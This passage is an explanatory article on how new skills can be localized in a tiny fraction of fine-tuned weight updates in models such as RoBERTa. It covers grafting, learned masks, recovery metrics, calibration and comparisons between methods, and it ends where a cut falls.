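# Sparse localization of new skills within fine-tuning weight updates

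## Fine-tuning, weight updates and masks

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on general data and trains it further on one task. It can change every parameter (adjustable number) in the network, but most of those changes can turn out to be unnecessary. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million parameters, on tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They then set about 0.01% of the original model's parameters, fewer than 8,500 numbers, to their fine-tuned values and left the rest unchanged. The patched model reached over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

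Establishing that the skill is located in those 8,500 parameters is much harder than establishing the accuracy figure, partly because researchers use "localization" to refer to several different tests. A set of parameters can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### The model and its tasks

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) gave the model its general training, or pretraining, by having it fill in blanks in over 160 gigabytes of English text. Following the earlier model BERT, they selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), hid most of them, and adjusted the model to predict the original tokens. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and, unlike pretraining, needs labeled examples, though far fewer of them.

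The older way to fine-tune such a model is to attach a new output layer that chooses between the labels. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used prompt-based fine-tuning instead, with templates from *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020). For example, the review "No reason to watch it." becomes "No reason to watch it. It was ___.", and the model is trained to fill the blank with "terrible" for a negative review and "great" for a positive one. This adds no new parameters, so every fine-tuned parameter can be reset to its pretrained value.

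RoBERTa is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The base version represents each token as a vector (a list of 768 numbers) and passes these vectors through 12 layers. Each layer adds two contributions to every vector.

The first contribution comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. Query and key matrices determine how strongly each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what information passes along, and an output matrix writes the result back. Each layer has several of these units, called heads, working in parallel. The second comes from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Its first layer expands the vector into a longer list of activations, one per neuron, and its second layer compresses the list back to the original width.

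Besides these matrices, the network has two smaller kinds of parameter. LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned gain and shift to every coordinate. Biases are constants that the network adds after a matrix multiplication, and they make up about 0.1% of the parameters. Panigrahi and colleagues froze the embedding table, which turns tokens into their starting vectors. The 12 layers, not counting this table, hold about 85 million weights, so 0.01% of them is about 8,500.

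The test tasks were standard classification datasets:

- **SST-2 and MR:** is a film review positive or negative?
- **CR:** the same question for customer reviews of products.
- **MPQA:** the same question for opinions in news articles.
- **AG News:** which of four topics does a news item belong to?
- **MNLI and SNLI:** does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?
- **QNLI:** does a sentence contain the answer to a given question?
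- **QQP:** do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing?
- **MRPC:** do two sentences have the same meaning?

In this work, "skill" therefore means only the ability to pick the right label from two to four options on one dataset.

### The grafting formula

Write $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the list of all pretrained parameters and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the same list after fine-tuning. The weight update is the difference, $\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$; many papers call it the delta or the task vector. A mask $\gamma$ is a list of zeros and ones, one per parameter, that marks which entries of the update to keep. The parameters with a one form the region, and their fraction of all parameters is the kept share. (Many papers call this fraction the "sparsity", which is confusing, since a lower sparsity then means a sparser region.)

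Grafting gives the parameters in the region their fine-tuned values and leaves all others at their pretrained values:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, so a weight receives its full update if its mask entry is one and stays unchanged if the entry is zero. The weights are not trained further after masking, although finding a good mask requires a separate optimization.

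For example, suppose a toy sentiment classifier has four parameters, one weight for each of the words "fun", "dull", "never" and "somehow". It adds up the weights of the words that occur in a review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Review A, "Somehow fun, never dull", is positive. Review B, "Fun turned dull", is negative.

| Model | fun | dull | never | somehow | Score of A | Score of B |
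|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.6 | −1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Weight update | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | | |
| Graft, mask (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Graft, mask (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Pruned to "never" only | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

The pretrained model gets A wrong and the fine-tuned model gets it right. Copying only the fine-tuned weight for "never" into the pretrained model, a kept share of 25%, corrects the error. The model still gets A wrong if the weights for "fun" and "somehow" are copied instead, even though the kept share is then 50%.

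Other researchers apply the same operation to larger pieces of a model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, transplant the weights of one attention head or one neuron at a time. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) swaps whole components in Llama 3, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma, and can do so at some token positions but not others. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses "grafting" more loosely, to mean fitting an entire update on a base model and adding it to a later, post-trained version of that model, with no mask. A result about "grafting" in one of these senses need not hold in the others.

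### Two ways to score a graft

Recovery is the grafted model's accuracy divided by the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The 95% in the headline finding is a recovery. Recovered gain is stricter, because it subtracts what the pretrained model could already do:

$$\text{recovered gain} = \frac{A_{\text{graft}} - A_{\text{pre}}}{A_{\text{ft}} - A_{\text{pre}}}$$

Here $A$ stands for accuracy. If a pretrained model scores 80%, the fine-tuned model 90% and the graft 86%, recovery is 86/90, or about 96%. But the recovered gain is only 6/10, because the graft has lost 40% of what fine-tuning added.

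A model's accuracy before fine-tuning can inflate a graft's recovery score, by amounts that differ a lot between tasks. *Don't Stop Pretraining?* (2023) reports that prompt-based fine-tuning raised a prompted model's accuracy from 83.6% to 95.2% on SST-2 and from 50.8% to 85.4% on MNLI. A graft that copies no parameters would therefore score a recovery of 88% on SST-2 and 59% on MNLI, although its recovered gain would be zero on both.

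Panigrahi and colleagues report a result close to this empty graft. When they grafted a random 0.01% of the parameters, RoBERTa scored 77.8% on SST-2, against 92.3% for the fine-tuned model, a recovery of 84%. Grafting ten times as many random parameters gave the same score, so 77.8% is probably the pretrained model's own accuracy.

The headline finding holds under the stricter measure. On QNLI, a random graft scored 50.7%, about chance, while the learned graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. The learned graft therefore reached 96% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and it recovered about 91% of the gain when the random graft replaces the pretrained model as the baseline. That is still a lot for 8,500 parameters, though the same recovery figure would be much less impressive on an easy sentiment task.

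The same ratio can be computed with measures other than accuracy. Sun and colleagues use how far a transplanted component moves the base model's activations towards a direction associated with following instructions. Terms also differ between papers. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, use "recovery" for what is called the recovered gain here, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

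### Sufficient and necessary regions

A region is sufficient if grafting its fine-tuned values onto the pretrained model gives that model the task performance. It is necessary if resetting the region to its pretrained values makes the fine-tuned model lose that performance.

Reverting a region to its pretrained values gives the same model as grafting everything outside it, so a region is necessary exactly when the rest of the update is not sufficient on its own. In the toy model, the weight for "never" is both sufficient and necessary, because grafting it alone fixes review A, and reverting it makes the fine-tuned model get A wrong again. But a region can have one property without the other. If two separate regions are each sufficient, neither is necessary, because reverting one leaves the other in place.

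Liao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to recognize 13 concepts in synthetic financial charts, which raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. When they kept only the updates to the attention value and output matrices, the model scored 82.2%, recovering 81% of the gain. But reverting the same matrices in the fully fine-tuned model did not lower accuracy at all, so the 81% recovery is not good evidence that chart recognition is located in them. The feed-forward updates alone recovered 99% of the gain, and reverting them lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

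The overlap was less complete elsewhere. On photographs of aircraft, a harder task for the model, reverting the value and output matrices lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, and reverting the feed-forward updates lowered it by 12.7. Accuracy can also miss damage, since reverting the value and output matrices shrank the margin by which the correct class beat its nearest rival in all five settings that Liao and colleagues tried, including the charts, where accuracy held steady. The experiment shows that a sufficiency result cannot rule out redundancy, but the regions it tested are whole groups of matrices, thousands of times larger than a 0.01% mask, so it does not show that sparse regions are redundant in the same way.

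Panigrahi and colleagues' main result is about sufficiency, but much of the wider literature tests necessity, so a claim that a skill is located in certain parameters could rest on either. According to *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), recent studies of "capability regions" in large language models validate a region by removing it and checking that the target ability suffers while general language ability mostly survives.

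### Why a small region is surprising, and why it is not a small model

Each step of fine-tuning computes, for every trainable parameter, which direction of change would reduce the error, and then adjusts all of them at once. Ordinary training has no term that rewards concentrating the change in a few places, so one would naturally expect a new skill to be spread all over the network. Panigrahi and colleagues initially expected skills to be "diffused".

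The weight change is often spread out when measured by size, including in much larger models. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with reasoning-trained versions of them in six pairs ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The weight change extended across the layers and had essentially no correlation (a median of −0.014) with the layers where internal representations had shifted most. Yet copying one contiguous span of those shifted layers into an instruction-tuned sibling model raised its accuracy on a set of 87 mathematics problems by 3.2 percentage points on average. The spans covered 15–35% of all layers, which is far less sparse than the RoBERTa result, but the finding still supports the more general point that how far the weights moved is a poor guide to which changes are useful.

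A 0.01% region works only together with the rest of the network, unlike a pruned subnetwork, where all other weights are set to zero. Researchers studying the "lottery ticket hypothesis", for example, look for a small pruned subnetwork that performs as well as the full network after retraining. For fine-tuned language models, such subnetworks usually keep more than 10% of the weights. Panigrahi and colleagues pruned their own fine-tuned model without retraining it, and even masks that kept 90% of the parameters failed to capture any skill.

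The last row of the toy table shows why. With every weight except the one for "never" set to zero, the model still classifies review A as positive, but it no longer treats "dull" as negative and can't classify review B. Grafting keeps what the model had already learned about "dull". Similarly, the 8,500 numbers in RoBERTa raise the pretrained network's accuracy on SST-2 from about 78% to 92%, and they depend on the other 85 million weights to do so.

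## How a mask is learned that picks out the parameters a task needs

Grafting 8,500 parameters onto RoBERTa only works with the right 8,500, since a random choice adds nothing measurable. Panigrahi and colleagues write the choice as a minimization problem:

$$\min_{\gamma \in \{0,1\}^{d},\; \|\gamma\|_0 \le s} \; \mathcal{L}\big(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

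Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ is the task loss, which is high when the model gives the correct labels a low probability. $\|\gamma\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask, and $s$ is the largest number allowed. The goal is to find the mask with at most $s$ ones whose graft has the lowest loss on labeled examples of the task.

There are too many masks to try one by one, since the number of ways to pick 8,500 parameters out of 85 million has almost 38,000 digits. Testing each parameter on its own would take 85 million evaluations and miss parameters that only help in combination. Gradient descent, the method that trains the network itself, does not apply directly either, because it needs the slope of the loss with respect to each mask entry, and that slope is not defined when an entry can only be 0 or 1.

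### Turning zeros and ones into something trainable

The way out is to let mask entries take values in between. Each entry $\gamma_i$ becomes the sigmoid of an ordinary real number $S_i$:

$$\gamma_i = \sigma(S_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-S_i}}$$

A very negative $S_i$ gives a mask entry near 0, a large positive one gives an entry near 1, and $S_i = 0$ gives exactly 0.5. An entry of 0.3 means that the parameter receives 30% of its update. A small change in $S_i$ now changes the loss by a small amount, and the chain rule gives the slope:

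$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} \cdot (\theta_{\text{ft},i} - \theta_{\text{pre},i}) \cdot \sigma(S_i)\big(1 - \sigma(S_i)\big)$$

The gradient for each entry of $S$ depends on how sensitive the loss is to the corresponding weight, how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved that weight, and how steep the sigmoid is at that entry's current value. Only $S$ changes during mask training.

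The toy sentiment classifier shows one such update. Before fine-tuning it wrongly scores "Somehow fun, never dull" at −0.2, on the negative side. Suppose every $S_i$ starts at −2, so that each weight gets 12% of its update and the score is −0.08. With the usual logistic loss and a learning rate of 50, one step of gradient descent gives:

| | fun | dull | never | somehow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
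| Mask entry at the start | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Slope of the loss in the mask entry | −0.052 | 0 | −0.520 | 0.052 |
| $S$ after one step | −1.73 | −2.00 | 0.73 | −2.27 |
| Mask entry after one step | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Rounded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A negative slope means that raising the entry lowers the loss. The entry for "never" rises sharply. The entry for "dull" doesn't change, because fine-tuning never changed that weight and there is nothing to copy. The entry for "somehow" falls, because fine-tuning moved that weight in the wrong direction for this review. Rounding the entries produces the mask that repaired this review earlier.

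### Starting from the most-moved parameters

Panigrahi and colleagues do not start from a blank mask in their main experiments. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Rank all parameters by how far fine-tuning moved them, and put the top 0.001%, about 850 of them, into a starting mask $\gamma_{\text{base}}$.
2. Give every parameter an $S_i$ so low that $\sigma(S_i)$ is almost zero.
3. Run 100 steps of gradient descent on $S$, using 1,024 labeled examples per step and a learning rate of $10^7$.
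4. Stop there, with a region of at most 0.01% of the parameters.

In this version $\sigma(S_i)$ is not the mask entry itself. It measures how far to flip the starting entry:

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{base}} \odot (1 - \sigma(S)) + (1 - \gamma_{\text{base}}) \odot \sigma(S)$$

When $\sigma(S_i)$ is zero, the parameter keeps its starting status, and when it is one, the status flips, which removes a selected parameter from the mask or adds an unselected one. The starting mask contains 850 parameters and the final region can contain 8,500, so flips can add most of the parameters in the final region.

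The mask's learning rate is $10^7$, while the same researchers used rates of 0.01 or less to fine-tune the model itself. The mask needs a much larger rate because the slope formula multiplies three numbers that are tiny for most weights: the distance fine-tuning moved the weight, the sensitivity of the loss to that weight, and the slope of the sigmoid where training starts. With a much smaller rate, the mask would barely change within 100 steps.

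This objective does not penalize large regions. The region stays small because it starts small and training ends early. Panigrahi and colleagues mention that an explicit penalty could also keep it small, but they found that a few gradient steps were enough. Without a penalty, the region's size is controlled only indirectly, through the combination of starting mask, learning rate and number of steps. When they fine-tuned on up to 50,000 examples per class instead of 4,096, they also trained the masks for ten times as many epochs (passes through the data), and the smallest regions they report for that setting are 0.03% of the parameters.

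The starting mask also affects the final region. In a model trained on eight tasks at once, the tasks' final regions overlapped more when they all started from the same mask of most-moved parameters than when they started from an empty mask. Some of the overlap between two learned regions can therefore come from the procedure rather than from the tasks.

### Charging a price for every parameter kept

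He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, dropped the flipping construction. They use one sigmoid per parameter as the mask entry, and add a penalty on the total:

$$\min_{S} \; \mathcal{L}\big(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sigma(S) \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})\big) + \lambda \|\sigma(S)\|_1$$

The L1 norm $\|\sigma(S)\|_1$, which is the sum of all the mask entries, replaces the count $\|\gamma\|_0$ because the count has no usable gradient. $\lambda$ sets the penalty per parameter. After training, every mask entry of 0.5 or more becomes 1 and the rest become 0.

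In the toy example, a penalty of 0.06 adds 0.06 to every slope. The slope for "fun" changes from −0.052 to +0.008, so its mask entry now falls. Copying "fun" would help, but by less than the penalty. The slope for "never" is still negative, at −0.46, so its mask entry still rises.

This version still uses the most-moved parameters as a starting point. He and colleagues set $S$ to 3 for these and 0 for the rest, then train for 10 epochs on 64 labeled examples per class, aiming to keep 1% of parameters. But $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so training begins from a model in which almost every parameter already has half its update. The search therefore mainly removes parameters, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues' search mainly adds them.

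The penalty may also remove entries very quickly. With the published settings of $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ and a learning rate of $10^7$, and if the code applies the formula as written, the penalty alone moves an entry from $S = 0$ to $S = -25$ in one step. The sigmoid is so flat there that the entry has almost no chance of returning. An entry avoids this only if copying it lowers the loss on the first batch of 16 examples at a rate above $10^{-5}$. On paper, much of the selection is therefore a single threshold test on the first few batches, and the remaining epochs adjust the entries that are left.

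He and colleagues compared the two methods on the same fine-tuned models. The merged columns give the accuracy of one model that combines the regions for all the tasks:

| Average accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned | Graft, L1 penalty | Graft, early stopping | Merged, L1 penalty | Merged, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, 12 language tasks | 81.1 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 image tasks | 90.5 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 79.9 | 78.1 |

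He and colleagues conclude that their masks are better, which is fair for images, where their masks scored higher on seven tasks and tied on the eighth. The language results are closer to even. The older method scored higher on seven of the twelve tasks, and the newer method's 0.3-point lead comes largely from TREC (sorting questions by type) and MNLI. The older masks also merged slightly better. He and colleagues suggest that early stopping leaves the masks half-optimized, which is plausible but would not explain why the language results are so close.

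It is harder to compare where the methods' chosen parameters sit. Panigrahi et al. found most of theirs in the attention value matrices, the first feed-forward layer and LayerNorm. He et al. report that most of their regions concentrate in LayerNorm, which makes sense only if it means that a LayerNorm parameter is much more likely to be chosen than a parameter of another kind. The 12 layers of RoBERTa-base contain about 37,000 LayerNorm parameters, and a 1% region has about 850,000 parameters, so LayerNorm can supply at most about 4% of the region.

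### Do cheaper masks work as well?

Mask training would be a waste of effort if a simple ranking picked equally good parameters. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this with Fisher information, which is roughly the average squared slope of the model's log-probabilities in a given parameter. A high value means that the model's predictions are sensitive to that parameter. Sung and colleagues had proposed the ranking in 2021 as a way to choose which parameters to train, and they compute it on the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues used it as a grafting mask instead:

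| Accuracy (%; F1 score for QQP) | Fine-tuned | Learned, 0.01% | Fisher, 0.01% | Random, 0.01% | Learned, 1% | Fisher, 1% | Random, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 78.7 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 91.0 | 71.8 | 67.8 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 | 86.5 | 78.9 | 50.7 |
| QQP | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 78.7 | 75.9 | 51.8 |

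On SST-2 the Fisher mask is nearly as good as the learned one, but on QNLI it recovers only 39% of the gain over the random graft, against 91% for the learned mask. The Fisher masks' accuracy also varies more, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points on QNLI when 0.01% of parameters are kept, against 0.6 for the learned masks. On AG News their score fell from 82.4% to 71.8% when the kept share rose from 0.1% to 1%, although the drop could be noise, since the standard deviation was 13.2 points.

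The other shortcut is to rank parameters by how far they moved during fine-tuning, which needs no labels. Panigrahi and colleagues compare learned, most-moved and random regions, and find that the learned regions give much higher accuracy when the share of parameters kept is small. They describe the most-moved parameters as neither a compact set nor closely tied to the task. In a similar comparison, He and colleagues found that the most-moved parameters work best for merging when 5–10% are kept, whereas learned masks need about 1%. But selecting and merging the regions for all twelve language tasks took about 5 minutes with the shortcut, compared with 85 minutes with learned masks.

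The slope formula suggests why both rankings fall short. Ranking by movement leaves out whether the loss is sensitive to a weight, ranking by Fisher information leaves out how far fine-tuning moved it, and neither accounts for whether the move helps or hurts on the task. Training the mask uses all three factors and recomputes their combined effect as other parameters enter and leave the region. Panigrahi and colleagues also tried choosing parameters by type, but regions made only of biases did not recover the skill.

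On SST-2, the Fisher region and the learned region both bring the model above 90%, yet their Jaccard overlap (shared parameters divided by parameters in either) is only 9.2%. If the regions are the same size, they share about a sixth of their parameters. That is still far more than the 0.005% Jaccard overlap expected from two random picks, so the shared parameters might account for most of the improvement. Grafting only those parameters would test this. Without that test, the learned region is sufficient for SST-2, but there is little reason to call it the skill's unique location. QNLI seems to allow fewer alternatives, since the Fisher region fails there.

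### Where learned masks come from

Learned masks are older than grafting, but the early ones worked differently, by switching weights off. *Piggyback* (2018) froze a network and learned a separate mask over its weights for each new task. Each weight has a real-valued score, and a hard threshold turns the scores into zeros and ones. The threshold has no useful slope, so the method calculates the gradient for the mask and applies it to the scores as if the threshold weren't there. This is called the straight-through estimator.

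In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on eleven language tasks. They report performance comparable to fine-tuning without changing the value of any pretrained weight. A mask needs one bit per parameter, so it takes about 3% of the memory of a fine-tuned copy stored in 32-bit numbers.

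Zhao and colleagues varied the share of BERT's weights that the mask removed at the start of training. Removing 95% gave bad results because it discarded most of what the model had learned. Removing 3–10% generally worked well, but removing only 1% hurt again, apparently because it left the optimizer too few options. A zero in these masks deletes a weight, as in pruning, so the masks have to keep most weights and can't be nearly as sparse as a grafting mask. The same experiments also show that a model can learn a task through the choice of mask alone, without fine-tuned values, so some of a graft's accuracy could come from the mask search.

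With a threshold, every training step evaluates a zero-or-one mask, but the gradient is only an approximation. A sigmoid makes the gradient exact, but the model being trained then has fractional updates, which the final model is not meant to have.

Other methods control the number of ones in the mask more directly. Panigrahi and colleagues cite 2020 work by Gordon and colleagues, who added an L0 penalty, which penalizes the count itself, to fine-tuning so that it would update only a few layers. *MaskLLM* (2024) prunes large language models by learning a probability distribution over mask patterns for each small block of consecutive weights (four in its main illustration). It samples patterns with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of a random draw that lets gradients pass through. Experiments on several large models ran into vanishing gradients because pruning fills the network with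 zeros, so *MaskLLM* adds a loss term that keeps the remaining weights large. This is evidence that mask learning can work on large models, but it comes only from pruning. Grafting avoids this cause of vanishing gradients, though the flat ends of the sigmoid are still a problem.

### Where the procedure breaks

Rounding can undo the training. If mask training on the toy classifier ends with an entry of 0.4 for "never" and 0 for the other words, the soft-masked model scores the review at +0.2 and classifies it correctly. Rounding turns the 0.4 into 0, which restores the pretrained model and its wrong answer. In a real network, thousands of such fractions could together produce a low loss and then all be rounded to 0. The damage seems small in practice. He and colleagues measured accuracy after rounding, and their grafts lost only 0.7 points on language tasks and 1.0 on images, including any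 loss from rounding. The very large learning rate probably helps by pushing most entries far from 0.5.

The need for labeled data is a more serious limit, because people often share fine-tuned models without their training data. But masks learned from only 8 examples per class already worked better for merging than selecting the parameters that moved most. More data kept helping, and accuracy on the image tasks was still rising at 512 examples per class.

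Masks can be learned from related data instead of the original data, but the evidence for this is limited. He et al. took three fine-tuned versions of GPT2-XL, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on ARC (school science questions), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that test whether a model gives truthful answers). They learned the masks from other, similar datasets because using the test questions would have leaked the answers. With 1% of the parameters kept, recovery was 101% on ARC, 97% on MMLU and 89% on TruthfulQA.

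MMLU provides almost no evidence that mask learning works at this size, because the fine-tuned model scored only 27.3% and guessing among the four options would score 25%. The graft scored 26.4%. ARC provides better evidence, with 47.5% for the graft and 47.2% for the fine-tuned model.

Memory limits mask training in larger models. For each parameter, training has to store the pretrained weight, the weight update, the score in $S$ and the gradient of that score. At 32 bits each, these four numbers take 1.4 GB for the 85 million parameters of RoBERTa-base and 24 GB for GPT2-XL, which fits on the 48 GB graphics cards that He and colleagues used. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 112 GB, or 84 GB with the two fixed sets of weights stored at half precision, not counting the activations.

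## What a model keeps when only the chosen parameters are grafted

Panigrahi and colleagues tested their learned masks on 13 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, seven using single sentences and six using sentence pairs. The tasks include TREC (identifying the kind of answer a question calls for), Subj (judging whether a sentence from a film review is subjective or objective) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They fine-tuned the model with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 64 or 4,096 labeled examples per class, and repeated each run on five random samples of the data. Each graft copied at most 8,500 parameters. The choice of SGD matters because single-task models trained with the more common optimizer AdamW did not contain good grafts this sparse.

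### Accuracy and agreement

| Accuracy (%; F1 for MRPC and QQP) | Fine-tuned, 64 | Graft, 64 | Fine-tuned, 4,096 | Graft, 4,096 | Agreement, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 95.3 |
| CR | 90.2 | 89.5 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 96.6 |
| MR | 85.0 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 93.6 |
| MPQA | 85.4 | 84.1 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| TREC | 93.1 | 86.8 | – | – | – |
| AG News | 88.2 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 95.1 |
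| Subj | 91.2 | 91.7 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| QNLI | 77.8 | 76.7 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.9 |
| SNLI | 76.5 | 72.1 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 87.5 |
| MNLI | 67.5 | 64.6 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 86.4 |
| RTE | 66.9 | 66.2 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 88.6 |
| MRPC | 82.5 | 76.9 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| QQP | 68.7 | 66.9 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 93.3 |

With 4,096 examples per class, grafting lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points on single-sentence tasks and 3.4 points on sentence-pair tasks. Recovery was above 95% on all twelve tasks, though only just on MNLI (95.4%).

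With 64 examples, three tasks fall short of the claimed 95%, with TREC and MRPC at about 93% and SNLI at 94%. TREC has no run with 4,096 examples, so its only result is below 95%. TREC was also the weakest task when He and colleagues reran the same method on their own fine-tuned models, where the graft scored 88.4% and the fine-tuned model scored 93.8%. Their L1-penalty masks reached 91.8% on TREC, so the mask search probably causes some of the shortfall.

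The last column gives the share of test examples on which the graft and the fine-tuned model choose the same label. It averages 95% for single-sentence tasks and 89% for sentence-pair tasks (the paper's text gives slightly lower figures, 93% and 86%). On a task with two labels, one of the models must be right whenever they disagree, so agreement and accuracy together determine how many answers changed in each direction. On QNLI, the models disagree on 11.1% of examples and their accuracies differ by 3.3 points. The graft therefore gets 7.2% of examples wrong that the fine-tuned model got right, and 3.9% right that the fine-tuned model got wrong, which is about a third of the fine-tuned model's errors.

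Even on SST-2, where the accuracies are almost identical, the grafted and fine-tuned models give different answers on nearly 5% of reviews. The graft is therefore a slightly different classifier, and the recovery score doesn't measure that difference. To judge its size, it would help to know how often two separate fine-tuning runs agree, but Panigrahi and colleagues don't report that rate.

Panigrahi and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, a text generator of about the same size, and needed a region five times larger, up to 0.05% of the parameters. With 4,096 examples per class, the grafts lost 1.2 points on single-sentence tasks and 3.4 on sentence-pair tasks. They describe this too as recovering more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance, but by their own numbers the recovery was 94.5% on SNLI, 94.2% on MRPC and 93.5% on MNLI. With 64 examples per class, the graft scored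 54.1% on QNLI and fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 53.9%, both only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

More training data did not make the skill much harder to localize. With up to 50,000 examples per class, grafting 0.03% of the parameters scored 88.9% on QNLI, against 91.8% for full fine-tuning, and 85.9% on SNLI, against 88.6%. Quadrupling the region added only 0.7 points on QNLI and 0.4 on SNLI. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that each task may have its own "intrinsic dimensionality", since the region grew much less than the dataset. Their suggestion is speculative, because they also trained these masks for longer, which affects the region's size.

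These models all have around 100 million parameters. He and colleagues applied the method to GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion, but their grafts keep 1% of the parameters, so the results don't show whether 0.01% is enough at that size.

### How much of the improvement survives

Recovery gives the graft credit for what the pretrained model could already do. Panigrahi and colleagues report recovered gain only for a model trained on eight tasks at once, but their random grafts make it possible to estimate it for four of the single-task models. The table below is arithmetic on their published scores with 4,096 examples per class, using the 0.01% random graft in place of the pretrained model:

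| | Recovery, 0.01% kept | Recovered gain, 0.01% kept | Recovered gain, 0.1% kept | Recovered gain, 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 101% | 101% | 100% |
| AG News | 98% | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| QNLI | 96% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| QQP | 96% | 88% | 95% | 97% |

The main result holds under the stricter measure, but the loss on QQP rises from about 4% to about 12%. QQP's figure is rougher than the others because it uses the F1 score, which combines missed duplicates and false alarms, instead of accuracy. On both sentence-pair tasks, a larger region recovers more of the gain, so the 8,500 parameters leave out some helpful changes. On AG News, the extra parameters make no visible difference, but the graft's scores vary enough between runs that a difference of a few points could go unnoticed.

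### Confidence becomes more accurate

The grafted models lose some accuracy, but their stated confidence matches their accuracy much better. A classifier assigns a probability to each label, and a well-calibrated one is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

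$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 51 right (85%), and makes 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right (70%). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

With 4,096 examples per class, grafting reduced the average calibration error from 7.5 to 2.5 points on single-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on sentence-pair tasks. On QNLI, the error fell from 10.2 to 1.0. The fine-tuned QNLI model is right 88% of the time, so if it is overconfident throughout, an error of 10.2 means its average confidence is about 98%. The grafted model's confidence varies much more from one example to the next.

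This looks like a consequence of overfitting. The fine-tuned models reached 100% accuracy on their training examples, after which training can still lower the loss by making the model more confident. A graft of about 5,000 parameters cannot fit all the training examples, and Panigrahi and colleagues found that its training and test performance differed by only about 1%. Confidence that suits the training data therefore also suits the test data.

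They suggest that grafting could be most useful when data is scarce, because the usual way to fix poor calibration is to fit a correction on held-out examples. The number of examples needed grows at least with the inverse square of the target error, so halving the error takes at least four times as many. But grafting helps least when data is scarce. With 64 examples per class, it reduced calibration error by only about a third, from 11.0 to 7.2 points on single sentences and from 25.3 to 17.5 on pairs.

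### Accuracy on data from elsewhere

The larger benefit appears when the test data differs from the training data. Panigrahi and colleagues took models trained on QNLI, where the question is whether a sentence contains an answer, and tested them without further training on MNLI and SNLI, using only the pairs whose label was entailment or contradiction. They also tested models trained on MPQA's news opinions on reviews from SST-2 and Yelp. For comparison, they ran the same tests on LoRA, which freezes the network and trains a pair of thin matrices whose product it adds to a weight matrix:

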